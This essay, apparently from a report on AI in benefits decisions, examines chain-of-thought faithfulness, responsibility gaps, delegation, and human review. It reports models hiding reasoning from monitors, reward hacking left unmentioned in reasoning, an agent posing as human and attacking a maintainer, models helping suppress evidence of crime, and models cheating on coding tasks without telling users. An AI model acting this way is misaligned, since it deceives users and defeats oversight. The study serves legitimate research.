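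*Legibility is Not Interpretability* notes that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. An official can compare Marsh's recorded income with a limit in a few seconds, and a model that can do 40 minutes of mathematics without writing out its reasoning hardly needs to write that comparison down. AISI did not test benefit claims, but written reasons probably deserve the least confidence in short, routine decisions, which public offices make most often. They might deserve more confidence for a backdated award with several changes of income, because the model may have to write out the intermediate sums.

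AISI also told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, although they still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. The reasoning behind a benefit decision would be far shorter, so an office that told its model never to mention fraud indicators might get a record that doesn't mention them even though the model used them. AISI has no figures on how often models omit things without being told to.

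As recently as March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treated models' inability to control their chains of thought as a safeguard. But Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro already had strong control over its written reasoning, which nobody had noticed because the test for this did not exist when Google released the model.

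*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), a study at OpenAI, examines how well models reason without writing their reasoning down and how well they control what they write. Models that predict text better after their initial training also reason better without writing, and some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. Later training by trial and reward, or on text that other models wrote, can increase control over what a model writes. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for how much a model's written reasoning reveals, but take them together as a sign that it will reveal less as models improve. Developers pursue better text prediction for its own sake, so written reasoning can become less informative without anyone intending it.

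Training can make a model's stated reasons less complete. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any model the company released, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning too. A shortcut here is a way of earning a good score without doing the task properly. Words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent rarer in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26 per cent, the number that went unmentioned roughly quadrupled.

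In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty was probably the cause. One small run cannot show how large the effect would be in other settings. Avoiding such penalties may not be enough. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) suggests that rewarding a model only for final outputs that look good could also affect its reasoning, because the same parameters produce both. A provider would be applying this kind of reward if it trained its model to write refusal letters that readers found reasonable.

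### A refusal letter drafted by a model

In Marsh's original case, a scoring model produced the score of 0.7. If the office now has a language model draft the refusal letter from only the file and the outcome, the reasons in the letter will be guesses, because the language model played no part in the decision. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* deliberately elicited after-the-fact reasoning by giving models the answer and asking for "clear, convincing step-by-step reasoning that leads to this answer". A busy office might give its drafting model much the same instruction. The resulting letter could cite Marsh's irregular hours, which added 0.10 to her score, and omit the income figure, which added 0.35. Marsh would find nothing to dispute, because she does work irregular hours.

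The office can reduce this risk by giving the drafter the scoring model's feature attributions and having someone check the draft against them. The letter would then be about as faithful as the attributions.

When the language model itself recommended the refusal, the office can test the stated reason before sending the letter. It could replace the old income figure with one below the limit and run the claim, say, 20 times. If the model still recommends refusal nearly every time, income did not decide the case and the office should not give it as the reason. If the recommendation changes, income mattered, but other factors may have too. The office would have to test for those separately, for example by changing only Marsh's name or address. Testing every claim this way would be expensive, but testing a sample would at least show how often the model's letters give a reason that made no difference.

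The letter should also state the income figure and the employer's return it came from, because Marsh, like Keller, can spot a wrong entry only if the letter mentions it.

### Human officials rationalise too

A defender of these letters can reply that people do no better. In a 1977 review, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to pick the pair on the right, but none gave its position as a reason. This closely resembles Turpin's multiple-choice experiment. An official who disliked Marsh because of her address might sincerely write that her documents were incomplete.

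A model's reasons are not worthless simply because they may be unfaithful, since the same argument would condemn most official letters. Whether it is a double standard to demand more of machines is a wider question about legitimacy. But Wasserman Rozen and colleagues expect officials to take more care when they must give reasons, and that extra care is missing when software drafts the letter after the decision. A tribunal can also question the official about what she read and when, whereas questioning the model would only produce another after-the-fact account. And a single model may write every letter the office sends, so one undisclosed influence could affect thousands of claimants in the same way.

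A model is easier to test than an official. The office can run Marsh's claim through the model hundreds of times, changing one detail each time, but it cannot make an official forget the file and read it again with a different address. An office that runs these tests could learn more about what affects its model's decisions than it has ever known about its staff's. Without the tests, it has less reason to trust the model's letter, however fluent, than a letter from an official who read the file.

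### Checking the reason against the file

Another reply is that the cause of the recommendation hardly matters, because anyone can compare the stated reason with the file. If the letter gives Marsh's income as the reason, the tribunal can look up the figure, find that it is out of date and overturn the refusal without knowing what happened inside the model.

This is largely right where a rule settles the outcome from a few recorded facts. If everyone above the limit is ineligible and everyone below it qualifies, the refusal is correct or incorrect regardless of how the model reached it. The tribunal is then checking whether the refusal is justified, and a stated reason that misdescribes the model's process can still justify it if the facts and the rule support that reason.

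The reply is weaker when the office has to make a judgement, such as whether a claimant's account of her living arrangements is credible. A file often contains reasonable grounds for deciding either way, and a model can cite the ones that support its recommendation. If the stated ground was not what led to the recommendation, disproving it may do little to change the outcome. If Marsh won her point about the income and the same model reconsidered her claim, she could receive a second refusal that cites her irregular hours.

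Checking the file cannot expose discrimination either. Suppose the model recommends refusing people with foreign names more often than others whose documents have the same gaps. Each letter mentions a document that really is missing from the file. An auditor would find the pattern only by comparing many decisions, or by changing the names and rerunning the claims.

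## When no one meets the conditions for responsibility

A tribunal may learn exactly how Leila Marsh's refusal came about and still find nobody to blame, because no person involved knew that the income figure was out of date. Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) gave this problem its usual name.

### Matthias's argument

Matthias reasons roughly as follows:

1. It is just to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control to act otherwise.
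2. A machine that goes on learning while in use will sometimes act in ways that neither its manufacturer nor its operator could predict or control.
3. Society ordinarily looks to the manufacturer or the operator when a machine causes harm.
4. For some harms, therefore, there is nobody whom it would be just to hold responsible.

One of his examples is a lift system in an office tower that keeps adjusting to the building's traffic. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses an important meeting. The system learns by trial and error, so the manufacturer cannot eliminate mistakes without stopping the learning. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will fall, but it cannot predict what the lifts will do on a particular afternoon.

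Matthias grants that harm without a culprit is not new. If a technician on Earth loses a Mars vehicle in a sandstorm because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, nobody is at fault and society bears the cost. He worries that such cases will multiply, because people will not give up learning machines that do work simpler programs cannot.

The second premise does not quite fit Marsh's case. The scoring model does not have to change after the office installs it, and neither does the language model behind the agent. The agent was unpredictable because it chose steps that nobody had written. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that learning only worsens a problem that large organisations can create without it.

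Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) applies similar reasoning to autonomous weapons. Suppose a weapon that selects its own targets bombs soldiers trying to surrender. Its programmers may have warned of the risk, and they cannot control what a system designed to choose for itself will do. The commanding officer sent it into battle but did not pick the target. Punishing the weapon would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow considers blaming the officer anyway, as armies do when artillery goes astray, but thinks this becomes less fair as the weapon decides more for itself.

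Sparrow also holds that a war is just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it. This makes the responsibility gap a reason not to use the weapon at all. Matthias does not rely on this premise, which would be harder to defend for a benefits office because the office can reverse a wrong refusal.

### Four gaps and what an explanation could close

Matthias and Sparrow are mainly concerned with blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call it a culpability gap when no one can be blamed for a harm because everyone who contributed to it has a legitimate excuse, namely that they could not reasonably have predicted or prevented it. An explanation may reveal that an excuse is false, for example if the agent's log shows that a manager ignored a warning about outdated returns. If every excuse is genuine, the explanation confirms that no one is to blame. But it also removes the excuse for the future,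 since an office that knows its agent uses outdated returns can foresee the next wrong refusal.

People also owe one another answers to ordinary why-questions, even when nobody is trying to assign blame. A doctor who relies on an opaque diagnostic system may be unable to give a patient the reasons for a diagnosis. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call this a moral accountability gap. A faithful explanation of the system helps most directly with this gap, although the doctor also needs the time and willingness to discuss it.

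A public accountability gap opens when public bodies cannot explain their conduct to a forum such as a tribunal. Officials who met claimants once had considerable discretion. Much of it has passed to programmers and data analysts, often in private companies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's accounts of contractors who ran welfare systems for American states and could not or would not say why the systems had failed. A feature attribution would show Marsh's tribunal how much her income counted, but not who decided to connect the agent to employers' returns, and it would not oblige a contractor to answer questions.

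The remaining gap is in active responsibility, the duty to prevent harm. An engineer may believe that her job ends with an accurate model, or she may know better but lack the training or confidence to resist pressure from her managers. Explaining a refusal afterwards cannot change what she did, although expecting to explain it might have made her more careful. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore warn against "technical solutionism", the hope that more explainable AI will solve problems that are partly social and political.

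### Many hands along a supply chain

Marsh's case has so far involved a vendor, an office and an official, but a realistic chain is longer. Suppose a data company supplies the employers' returns, the vendor provides the scoring model, and a contractor, called an integrator, connects both to the agent. The office deploys the combined system, and the official approves the refusals.

The data company knows that some returns are more than a year old but not what the office uses them for. The vendor assumed that incomes would be current. The integrator could not see how heavily the model weighs income, so it had no reason to think the date mattered and designed a summary with a space for income but none for its date. The office cannot inspect the model, and the official sees only an income figure and a score. If the warning about old returns had an 80 per cent chance of being passed on at each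 of the four handovers, it would have a 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent, chance of reaching the official.

Each additional party thus makes the system more opaque, and this opacity protects the parties because each can plead ignorance and blame another. Their records may not show who is responsible. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, notes that connected systems often log events in different formats and keep the logs for different periods, so organisations that comply with every rule may still be unable to reconstruct a decision.

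Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, searched 15 academic papers and interviews with 27 AI professionals for conditions that prevent accountability. They grouped them into 20 themes and nine broader categories. They found eight links between categories, counting a link only when at least three passages described one category as causing or strengthening the other. Many hands increase opacity, because every organisational boundary brings trade secrets and missing documentation. They also make it easier to shift blame. One engineer interviewed for the study imagined AI developers blaming a component from another company, as Boeing might blame a supplier.

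Opacity was the most common theme in the papers, with 54 passages. The interviewees talked more about unclear or conflicting rules, with 38 passages. Another 20 interview passages concerned practitioners who did not know about, or had no contact with, the standards for their work, a problem that none of the papers raised. These figures count what people discussed, so they do not measure how often each condition leads to harm. The study also did not test the causal links that the writers and interviewees claimed.

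Nguyen and colleagues also found 17 of the 20 conditions in OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. In one incident, an OpenClaw agent offered code to matplotlib, a widely used Python library. After the project rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on the maintainer. The agent posed as a human programmer, and its operator remained unidentified for more than a week. About a quarter of the online comments the maintainer saw sided with the agent.

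The study calls its conditions "constitutive", meaning that no amount of effort can produce accountability while the arrangement stays as it is. That term sounds more hopeless than the findings warrant, because according to the study, clearer roles, new rules or different incentives could in principle remove most of the conditions. For example, OpenClaw's operator was hard to find partly because nobody had to register the agent, and a law could require that. The exception is holding the AI system itself to account, which the study describes as impossible under any arrangement.

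### Whether the gaps exist or matter

Some philosophers think the problem is exaggerated. Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that AI creates no responsibility gap, because responsibility includes more than blame for the past. People can also respond to a harmful system by correcting it and preventing the harm from happening again. Correcting the system might give the next claimant a better agent, but it does not give Marsh anyone to blame. It also requires someone to accept the job, and the active responsibility gap arises because people may not see that job as theirs.

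Peter Königs, in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), asks pessimists to specify when responsibility gaps occur and why they matter. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci had argued that culpability gaps are worrying because people who can avoid blame have less incentive to be careful, victims are less likely to receive compensation, and public anger may fall on a scapegoat. The first two reasons are weaker than they look, since a fund can compensate victims and a regulator can fine an organisation without identifying a culprit. The danger of scapegoating is harder to dismiss. In Marsh's case, the obvious scapegoat is the official, whose name is on the refusal.

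Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that AI may create culpability gaps but compare them to the gaps left by the occasional bridge that collapses even though everyone took reasonable care. They would tolerate such gaps if the technology reduces the overall risk, keeps the risk to each individual low, and fails as rarely as is technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are acceptable, but reply that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, whereas the standard for AI is still in dispute. Until that dispute is settled, it is hard to tell whether a failure resulted from carelessness.

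### Responsibility for the choice to deploy

Perhaps the office's managers are responsible for the agent's mistakes, because they chose to use it and knew it would sometimes make them. Matthias anticipates this answer and replies that even if 97 per cent of lifts perform within 1 per cent of their optimum, we cannot use that figure to rule out errors or to decide who is responsible for one.

This seems to demand too much foresight. A restaurant that leaves fish out overnight cannot predict which customer will fall ill, but it is to blame when one does. Similarly, the managers needed to foresee only that the agent might use outdated figures, not Marsh's refusal in particular. They also needed to take reasonable precautions. In Thompson's narrower terms, we should ask who skipped the tests.

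Suppose instead that nobody skipped these precautions. The managers tried the agent on 5,000 old claims, found that it made fewer mistakes than their staff, and set up a fast appeal process. The refusal of Marsh's claim would be a foreseeable result of a defensible choice. The managers would owe her an explanation and a correction, but it would be hard to blame them. Holding people responsible for the choice to deploy therefore closes many apparent culpability gaps, but not those in which everyone took proper care.

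### Taking responsibility without fault

*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) proposes that those involved in using opaque healthcare AI voluntarily share responsibility for errors that are not strictly their fault. A hospital and its doctors might agree in advance to explain a wrong diagnosis, apologise for it and correct the patient's treatment. Unlike liability without fault, which a court can impose, this arrangement depends on people's willingness to come forward.

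A voluntary scheme would give the patient someone to talk to without requiring anyone to pretend that the doctor was careless. But the people who come forward may not have the power to change the system. In Marsh's case, a conscientious official might accept responsibility while the vendor relied on its contract. Nguyen and colleagues use the term "nominal responsibility" for cases where the person formally responsible has no authority to intervene. The scheme could easily produce more of these cases unless the organisations that control the system took part.

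### Making the AI system answerable

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the law could sometimes treat the AI system itself as the responsible party. It describes personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can divide up as it finds useful. An AI system could have a duty to pay for damage without a right to vote, and nobody would need to decide whether it is conscious.

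Leibo and colleagues' main example is an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers, outlives its owner and then causes harm. Maritime law offers a precedent. A ship's owner may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so a court can arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay the victims. A court could similarly seize an agent's funds or withdraw its registration. Leibo and colleagues admit that an agent might evade this by copying itself under a new identity, so the scheme would need identities that agents cannot easily discard.

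An engineer told Nguyen and colleagues that "we cannot put an algorithm to jail". Leibo and colleagues can reply that seizing an agent's money compensates people, and shutting it down prevents further harm, whether or not the agent understands what is happening. They add that punishing a machine may satisfy a human need for justice. This last point is a less convincing answer to Matthias, because people can feel satisfied without having found anyone who deserved blame.

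For agents with a known owner, they suggest a version of the *peculium*, a fund that Roman slave owners gave their slaves to trade with, which capped the owner's liability. Suppose Marsh's city gave its agent a £50,000 fund, and the agent wrongly refused 100 people £2,000 each. If the fund capped the city's liability, those people could recover only a quarter of their £200,000 loss. The case for personhood is strongest when there is no owner to pursue. A city can be sued and cannot disappear, so it should not be able to use its agent to limit its liability.

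### The Accountability Horizon theorem

*The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) presents a mathematical argument that no acceptable division of responsibility exists above a certain level of AI autonomy. The argument concerns feedback loops that contain at least one person and one AI agent. For example, a model recommends a treatment, a doctor responds, and the model adapts to the response.

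Each agent has two scores between 0 and 1. Executive autonomy is the probability that it acts outside the range its human supervisor would approve. Epistemic autonomy is the proportion of the information in its beliefs that the supervisor's beliefs do not reveal. An agent's compound autonomy is the product of the two scores, and Λ is the lowest compound autonomy of any AI agent in such a loop.

A division of responsibility assigns each participant i, human or artificial, a share ρᵢ. Tibebu and Shemtaga require it to satisfy four axioms:

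- **Attributability:** only participants who causally affect the outcome receive a share.
- **Foreseeability:** no share exceeds κᵢ, the probability that the outcome will occur, given what participant i knows and does.
- **Non-vacuity:** at least one share reaches a fixed minimum.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to 1.

They then argue that autonomy limits foresight, so that κᵢ ≤ 1 − Λ for everyone in the loop. If the smallest loop has n participants and only they can affect the outcome, it follows that

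1 = Σρᵢ ≤ n(1 − Λ), and therefore Λ ≤ 1 − 1/n

The Accountability Horizon is 1 − 1/n, or about 0.667 for a loop of three. In an invented example of a trading firm, Λ is 0.621, so each participant can bear up to 0.379 of the responsibility and the three together can bear up to 1.137, enough to cover all of it. If Λ rises to 0.70, the limits fall to 0.30 each and 0.90 together, so a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. The contradiction does not depend on non-vacuity.

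The result depends on its assumptions, and the foreseeability axiom is the most questionable because it treats a probability as a limit on blame. Suppose two drivers jump red lights, each with a 5 per cent chance of causing a crash, and they collide. Under the axiom, they can bear at most 10 per cent of the responsibility between them. Nobody bears the other 90 per cent, even though no AI is involved. Tibebu and Shemtaga appeal to the idea that liability should match the probability that the defendant caused the harm. But that is a different probability from the one in the axiom, and after this crash it is close to 100 per cent.

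The link between autonomy and foresight fails for common outcomes. If an agent refuses 90 per cent of claims by reasoning that nobody can follow, an official who knows the refusal rate can still predict a refusal with 90 per cent confidence. Yet the bound would put her foresight near zero as Λ approached 1. A looser bound in the paper's appendix accounts for how common the outcome is, but with it the contradiction no longer follows in general.

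The argument also excludes everyone outside the loop, including the manager who bought the system and the provider who trained it, by considering only outcomes that outsiders cannot affect. Tibebu and Shemtaga say every such loop produces such outcomes, because outsiders do not change the rules by which the participants respond. But outsiders can change what the participants respond to, for instance by supplying different data.

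Even below the threshold, responsibility may not fall on a human. In their medical example, the relevant loop consists of one physician and two AI models, and they classify the system as governable. Their method divides responsibility in proportion to foresight, so if all three had equal foresight, the models would bear two-thirds of it and Matthias's gap would remain.

Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the threshold on 3,000 simulated systems and found no exceptions. They calculated the unallocated responsibility with the theorem's formula, so the simulations check the program but, as Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge, provide no evidence about real systems.

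They also conclude that transparency cannot solve the problem if the level of autonomy is fixed. This is largely true by definition, because an explanation that reveals an agent's beliefs to its supervisor lowers the agent's epistemic autonomy. Suppose the least autonomous agent in a loop of three scores 0.9 for executive autonomy and 0.8 for epistemic autonomy, giving a Λ of 0.72. An explanation that lowered its epistemic score to 0.7 would reduce Λ to 0.63, which is below the threshold.

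The theorem does not apply to Marsh's refusal, because the work passed in one direction, from the agent to the model to the official. It also does not apply if a group can be responsible as a whole, as Tibebu and Shemtaga accept. Courts and tribunals already treat organisations this way. The city can answer for the refusal even if nobody can divide the responsibility among its staff and suppliers.

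## How responsibility shifts when people delegate to AI or review its output

Even when a city as a whole is responsible for a wrong refusal, individual people instruct its AI agent and check its output. Experiments suggest that people who delegate to a machine accept conduct they would avoid if they acted themselves, and that reviewers often miss a machine's mistakes.

### Cheating through a machine

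*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments, with more than 8,000 participants, on what people ask machines to do for them. In the basic task, a participant privately observes ten die rolls, reports each result and earns one US cent per point. An honest participant earns about 35 cents on average, while one who always reports a six earns 60. The gain from lying is small, but in earlier research the same task predicted fare-dodging and deceptive sales practices.

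In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a machine to report them, with no choice of method.

| Method | What a participant had to do to cheat | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting in person | Report a false number | about 95% |
| Writing rules | Tell the machine which false number to report for a given roll | about 75% |
| Choosing training data | Pick example reports that were inflated, sometimes or always | about 50% |
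| Setting a goal | Turn a seven-point dial away from "maximize accuracy" towards "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A second study let 801 people choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern.

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to plausible deniability. People like to think of themselves as honest, which is difficult when they have to spell out a lie. Someone who writes "if the die shows 2, report 6" has plainly ordered a lie, whereas turning a dial towards profit only expresses a preference, which the machine then satisfies by lying.

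This explanation fits the order of the results but not all of them. Honesty fell from 95 to 75 per cent even among people who wrote explicit rules and so could not deny what they had asked for. Köbis and colleagues had not expected this drop. They also asked participants about their moral emotions and found no clear pattern in the answers. The mechanism is therefore inferred from what people did, and distance from the act may itself account for part of the effect.

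The goal-setting figure also needs some care, because only one of the dial's seven settings is fully honest, so people who chose at random would look honest about 14 per cent of the time. But random choice would put only a sixth of the remaining participants on maximum profit, and between a third and a half of them chose it. The pattern also held when the researchers relabelled the dial and when they compared the numbers reported instead of counting cheats. Some participants who picked a middle setting may also have wanted a compromise between two vague aims rather than a lie.

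People usually instruct AI agents by giving them a goal. A benefits manager who tells an agent to "reduce overpayments" doesn't have to tell it to use old income records, and may not want to know whether it does. In the previous section, whether such a manager was to blame depended on foresight. The die-roll results give us reason to ask why the manager lacked that foresight, because people can choose an instruction partly for what it leaves unsaid. "I never told it to do that" is a weak excuse when the speaker could have given a more exact instruction and preferred not to.

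### Obedient machines and reluctant people

In a third study, 390 people wrote plain-language instructions for both a human agent and a language model. By their own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as with explicit rules. Participants did not ask the language model to cheat significantly more often than they asked the human agent.

In a fourth study, participants played a tax game in which they earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, with 35 per cent of the declared amount going to the Red Cross. Here, participants instructing a machine did intend slightly more cheating than those instructing a person. On average, they wanted the machine to declare 82.9 per cent of their income, while those instructing a person wanted 85.0 per cent declared.

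The larger difference was in how often human and AI agents carried out requests to cheat. Human agents could earn a bonus by following their instructions, yet many refused. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, people carried out 42 per cent of the requests for maximum cheating in the die-roll task and GPT-4 carried out 93 per cent. In the tax game the figures were 26 and 61 per cent. Even if the number of requests stayed the same, delegating to GPT-4 instead of a person would therefore add 51 acts of cheating for every 100 such requests in the die-roll task.

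Warnings helped, but only specific ones did so reliably. The most effective was a sentence at the end of the user's instructions that forbade misreporting die rolls under any circumstances. General reminders about fairness and integrity helped less. An organisation that relied on such warnings would have to foresee each form of cheating and forbid it explicitly.

The models in these studies (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) are now several generations old, and their compliance rates are out of date. Later tests used different tasks, so they cannot update the 93 per cent figure, but they show that models now differ widely. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) instructed 16 models to help a company suppress evidence of crime. Most complied, often after writing in their reasoning that they were covering up a crime. The leading OpenAI and Anthropic models resisted. According to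 the paper, the scenario closely resembled an earlier Anthropic experiment, so these models may have trained on similar examples or recognised the test.

*Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests and What to Do* (2026) found that models could identify breaches of research integrity when asked directly, yet still helped with some of the same requests. The models refused more often when given standing instructions to consider the norms of responsible research before answering. This is more encouraging than the die-roll results, since an organisation can write such an instruction once. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) found that added wording can also reduce compliance. Most models always obeyed a purchasing rule when it stated only what the law required, but adding information about penalties made all of them less compliant.

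Models may also cheat without being asked to. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave five models programming tasks that they could not complete honestly. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 combined attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86 per cent of its attempts, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69 per cent and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65 per cent. When those three cheated, they clearly told the user about the conflict only 27 per cent of the time. A manager who sets a goal could therefore benefit from cheating that she neither ordered nor heard about.

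With differences this large, deployers can be held responsible for which model they choose. Köbis and colleagues tested a version of that choice by letting participants pick an agent after seeing its past reports. Participants preferred dishonest agents, and they were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

### Automation bias

The official who approved Marsh's refusal was supposed to catch mistakes, but people do this badly when a machine has already given an answer. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to trust automated output too much. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a draft guide for organisations from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), describes how this bias can lead people to ignore their own knowledge or observations.

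In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms, each shown with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

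In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed written cases with advice from a language model. All had already had 20 hours of training in using AI. Half received sound advice throughout, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases. The average diagnostic score was 85 per cent in the first group and 73 per cent in the second. The training was not enough to prevent the errors from lowering scores, but without an untrained group for comparison, the trial cannot show whether the training helped.

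Some of this may be deference to advice in general. In experiments that Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published in 2023, participants making public-sector decisions were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. People can also distrust algorithms too much, especially in decisions about other people. But benefits officials seldom have a colleague's written recommendation for every file, and even ordinary deference becomes a serious problem when a model supplies thousands of recommendations a year.

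### What an override rate can show

One way to check whether reviewers affect decisions is to count how often they overrule the system. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into categories that determined what help they could get. Advisers were allowed to change the result but, according to early official figures, did so in fewer than one in a hundred cases.

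The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens attributes this partly to fear. The advisers' handbook stated that the system recorded every change, and a trainer warned them that the ministry would check and that they would "have to explain themselves". An adviser who accepted the algorithm's category had nothing to explain. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* adds heavy workloads, poor training and unclear guidelines as causes. If officials must give reasons only for disagreeing, the safest course is to agree, which complicates the idea, discussed earlier, that they take more care when they must give reasons. An employer could remove that incentive by asking for reasons in a random sample of all cases, including those where the reviewer accepted the result.

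An override rate alone does not show how well officials review a system's recommendations. A low rate may reflect an accurate system rather than passive reviewers, and a high rate may include many mistaken overrides. Suppose a model recommends 1,000 refusals, 50 of them wrong. An official who overturned 50 at random would catch only two or three of the errors, while one who overturned 20 might catch an error each time.

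An organisation can estimate the missing figure, the share of errors that reviewers detect, by planting known errors in the files they review. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens compares this to mystery shopping. If the benefits office added 40 files with known errors to an official's queue and she caught 10, her detection rate would be 25 per cent. At that rate, she would let 37 or 38 of the 50 wrong refusals go out.

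Reviewers also overturn correct results. Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, s the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of right ones that she wrongly overturns. Review reduces the number of mistakes only if

e × s > (1 − e) × f

With e at 5 per cent and s at 25 per cent, f must stay below about 1.3 per cent. An official who wrongly overturned 2 per cent of correct refusals would create more errors than she removed. The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, which is debatable. If wrongly refusing someone like Marsh is five times as bad as wrongly paying someone else, review is worthwhile as long as f stays below about 6.6 per cent.

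Planted errors are a useful test of reviewers only if they resemble real errors. The income figure in Marsh's summary looked normal and had no date. An official could catch every missing signature and misplaced comma in the test files and still approve that refusal, however long she spent reviewing it.

### The moral crumple zone

An official who approves such a refusal may be in what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called a "moral crumple zone" (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, a human operator with little control over an automated system can similarly take the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

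In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators had also blamed her inattention, but they criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing little about the complacency that automation predictably causes. Responsibility is hard to judge here because Vasquez was at fault, but she was the only person charged, although other people had designed a job in which she watched the car and rarely had to intervene.

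Experiments on blame partly support Elish's idea, which she based on case histories. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) described to participants crashes in which a person and a machine shared control of a car. When only one of them made a mistake, participants blamed that one more. When both did, participants blamed the machine less than they otherwise would, so the human bore more of the blame. The same might happen to Marsh's official if she overlooked a visible error by the agent.

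Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 people to act as jurors in a case against a radiologist. In one version, the radiologist had missed a bleed in a patient's brain. Half of the participants sided with the patient when an AI system had also missed the bleed, but 73 per cent did so when the system had detected it and the radiologist had disagreed. Reviewers who want to avoid blame therefore have good reason to go along with the AI, because they are blamed less for a mistake that it also made. Jurors were more lenient when they learned how often the system raised false alarms, so an organisation could give its reviewers some protection by recording how often the system errs.

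In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and argued that most people cannot do what these policies expect of them. He also argued that the promise of oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty algorithm, and then shifts responsibility from those who chose it to the staff who operate it. Green proposed that agencies show, before they adopt an algorithm, that its use is appropriate and that evidence supports the planned oversight. The public could then review and reject the plan.

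The argument shows that an agency should not cite a reader as its reason for trusting the system until it has tested what that reader catches, though it does not show that files are handled better without one. Marsh's city could have run such a test on old claims in a week. If it had included some claims with outdated incomes, it would have discovered that officials could not see the dates.

### Uber's automatic deactivations

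In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber EUR 824,990,000 for letting software block drivers' accounts. The investigation began because 171 French drivers complained to the French regulator, the CNIL, through the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation. The Dutch authority took charge because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam.

The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarizes a case about events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers because of suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were blocked. The Dutch authority found that Uber had broken the ban on fully automated decisions in the General Data Protection Regulation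 (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, and had not told drivers enough about how it made these decisions. According to the authority, Uber has stopped the practices. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling.

Uber disputes the facts and the size of the fine. According to Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company maintains that it never automated permanent deactivations, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that its policies included human review and a chance to object. It also points out that it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. The authority based the fine on Uber's worldwide turnover. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) calculates that the fine is about 1.85 per cent of that turnover.

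The figure of 126 covers one year and one ground for deactivation, so it does not show how many drivers lost income over the whole period. But reviewing those cases would have taken little staff time. At an hour per case, one employee would have finished in a little over three weeks.

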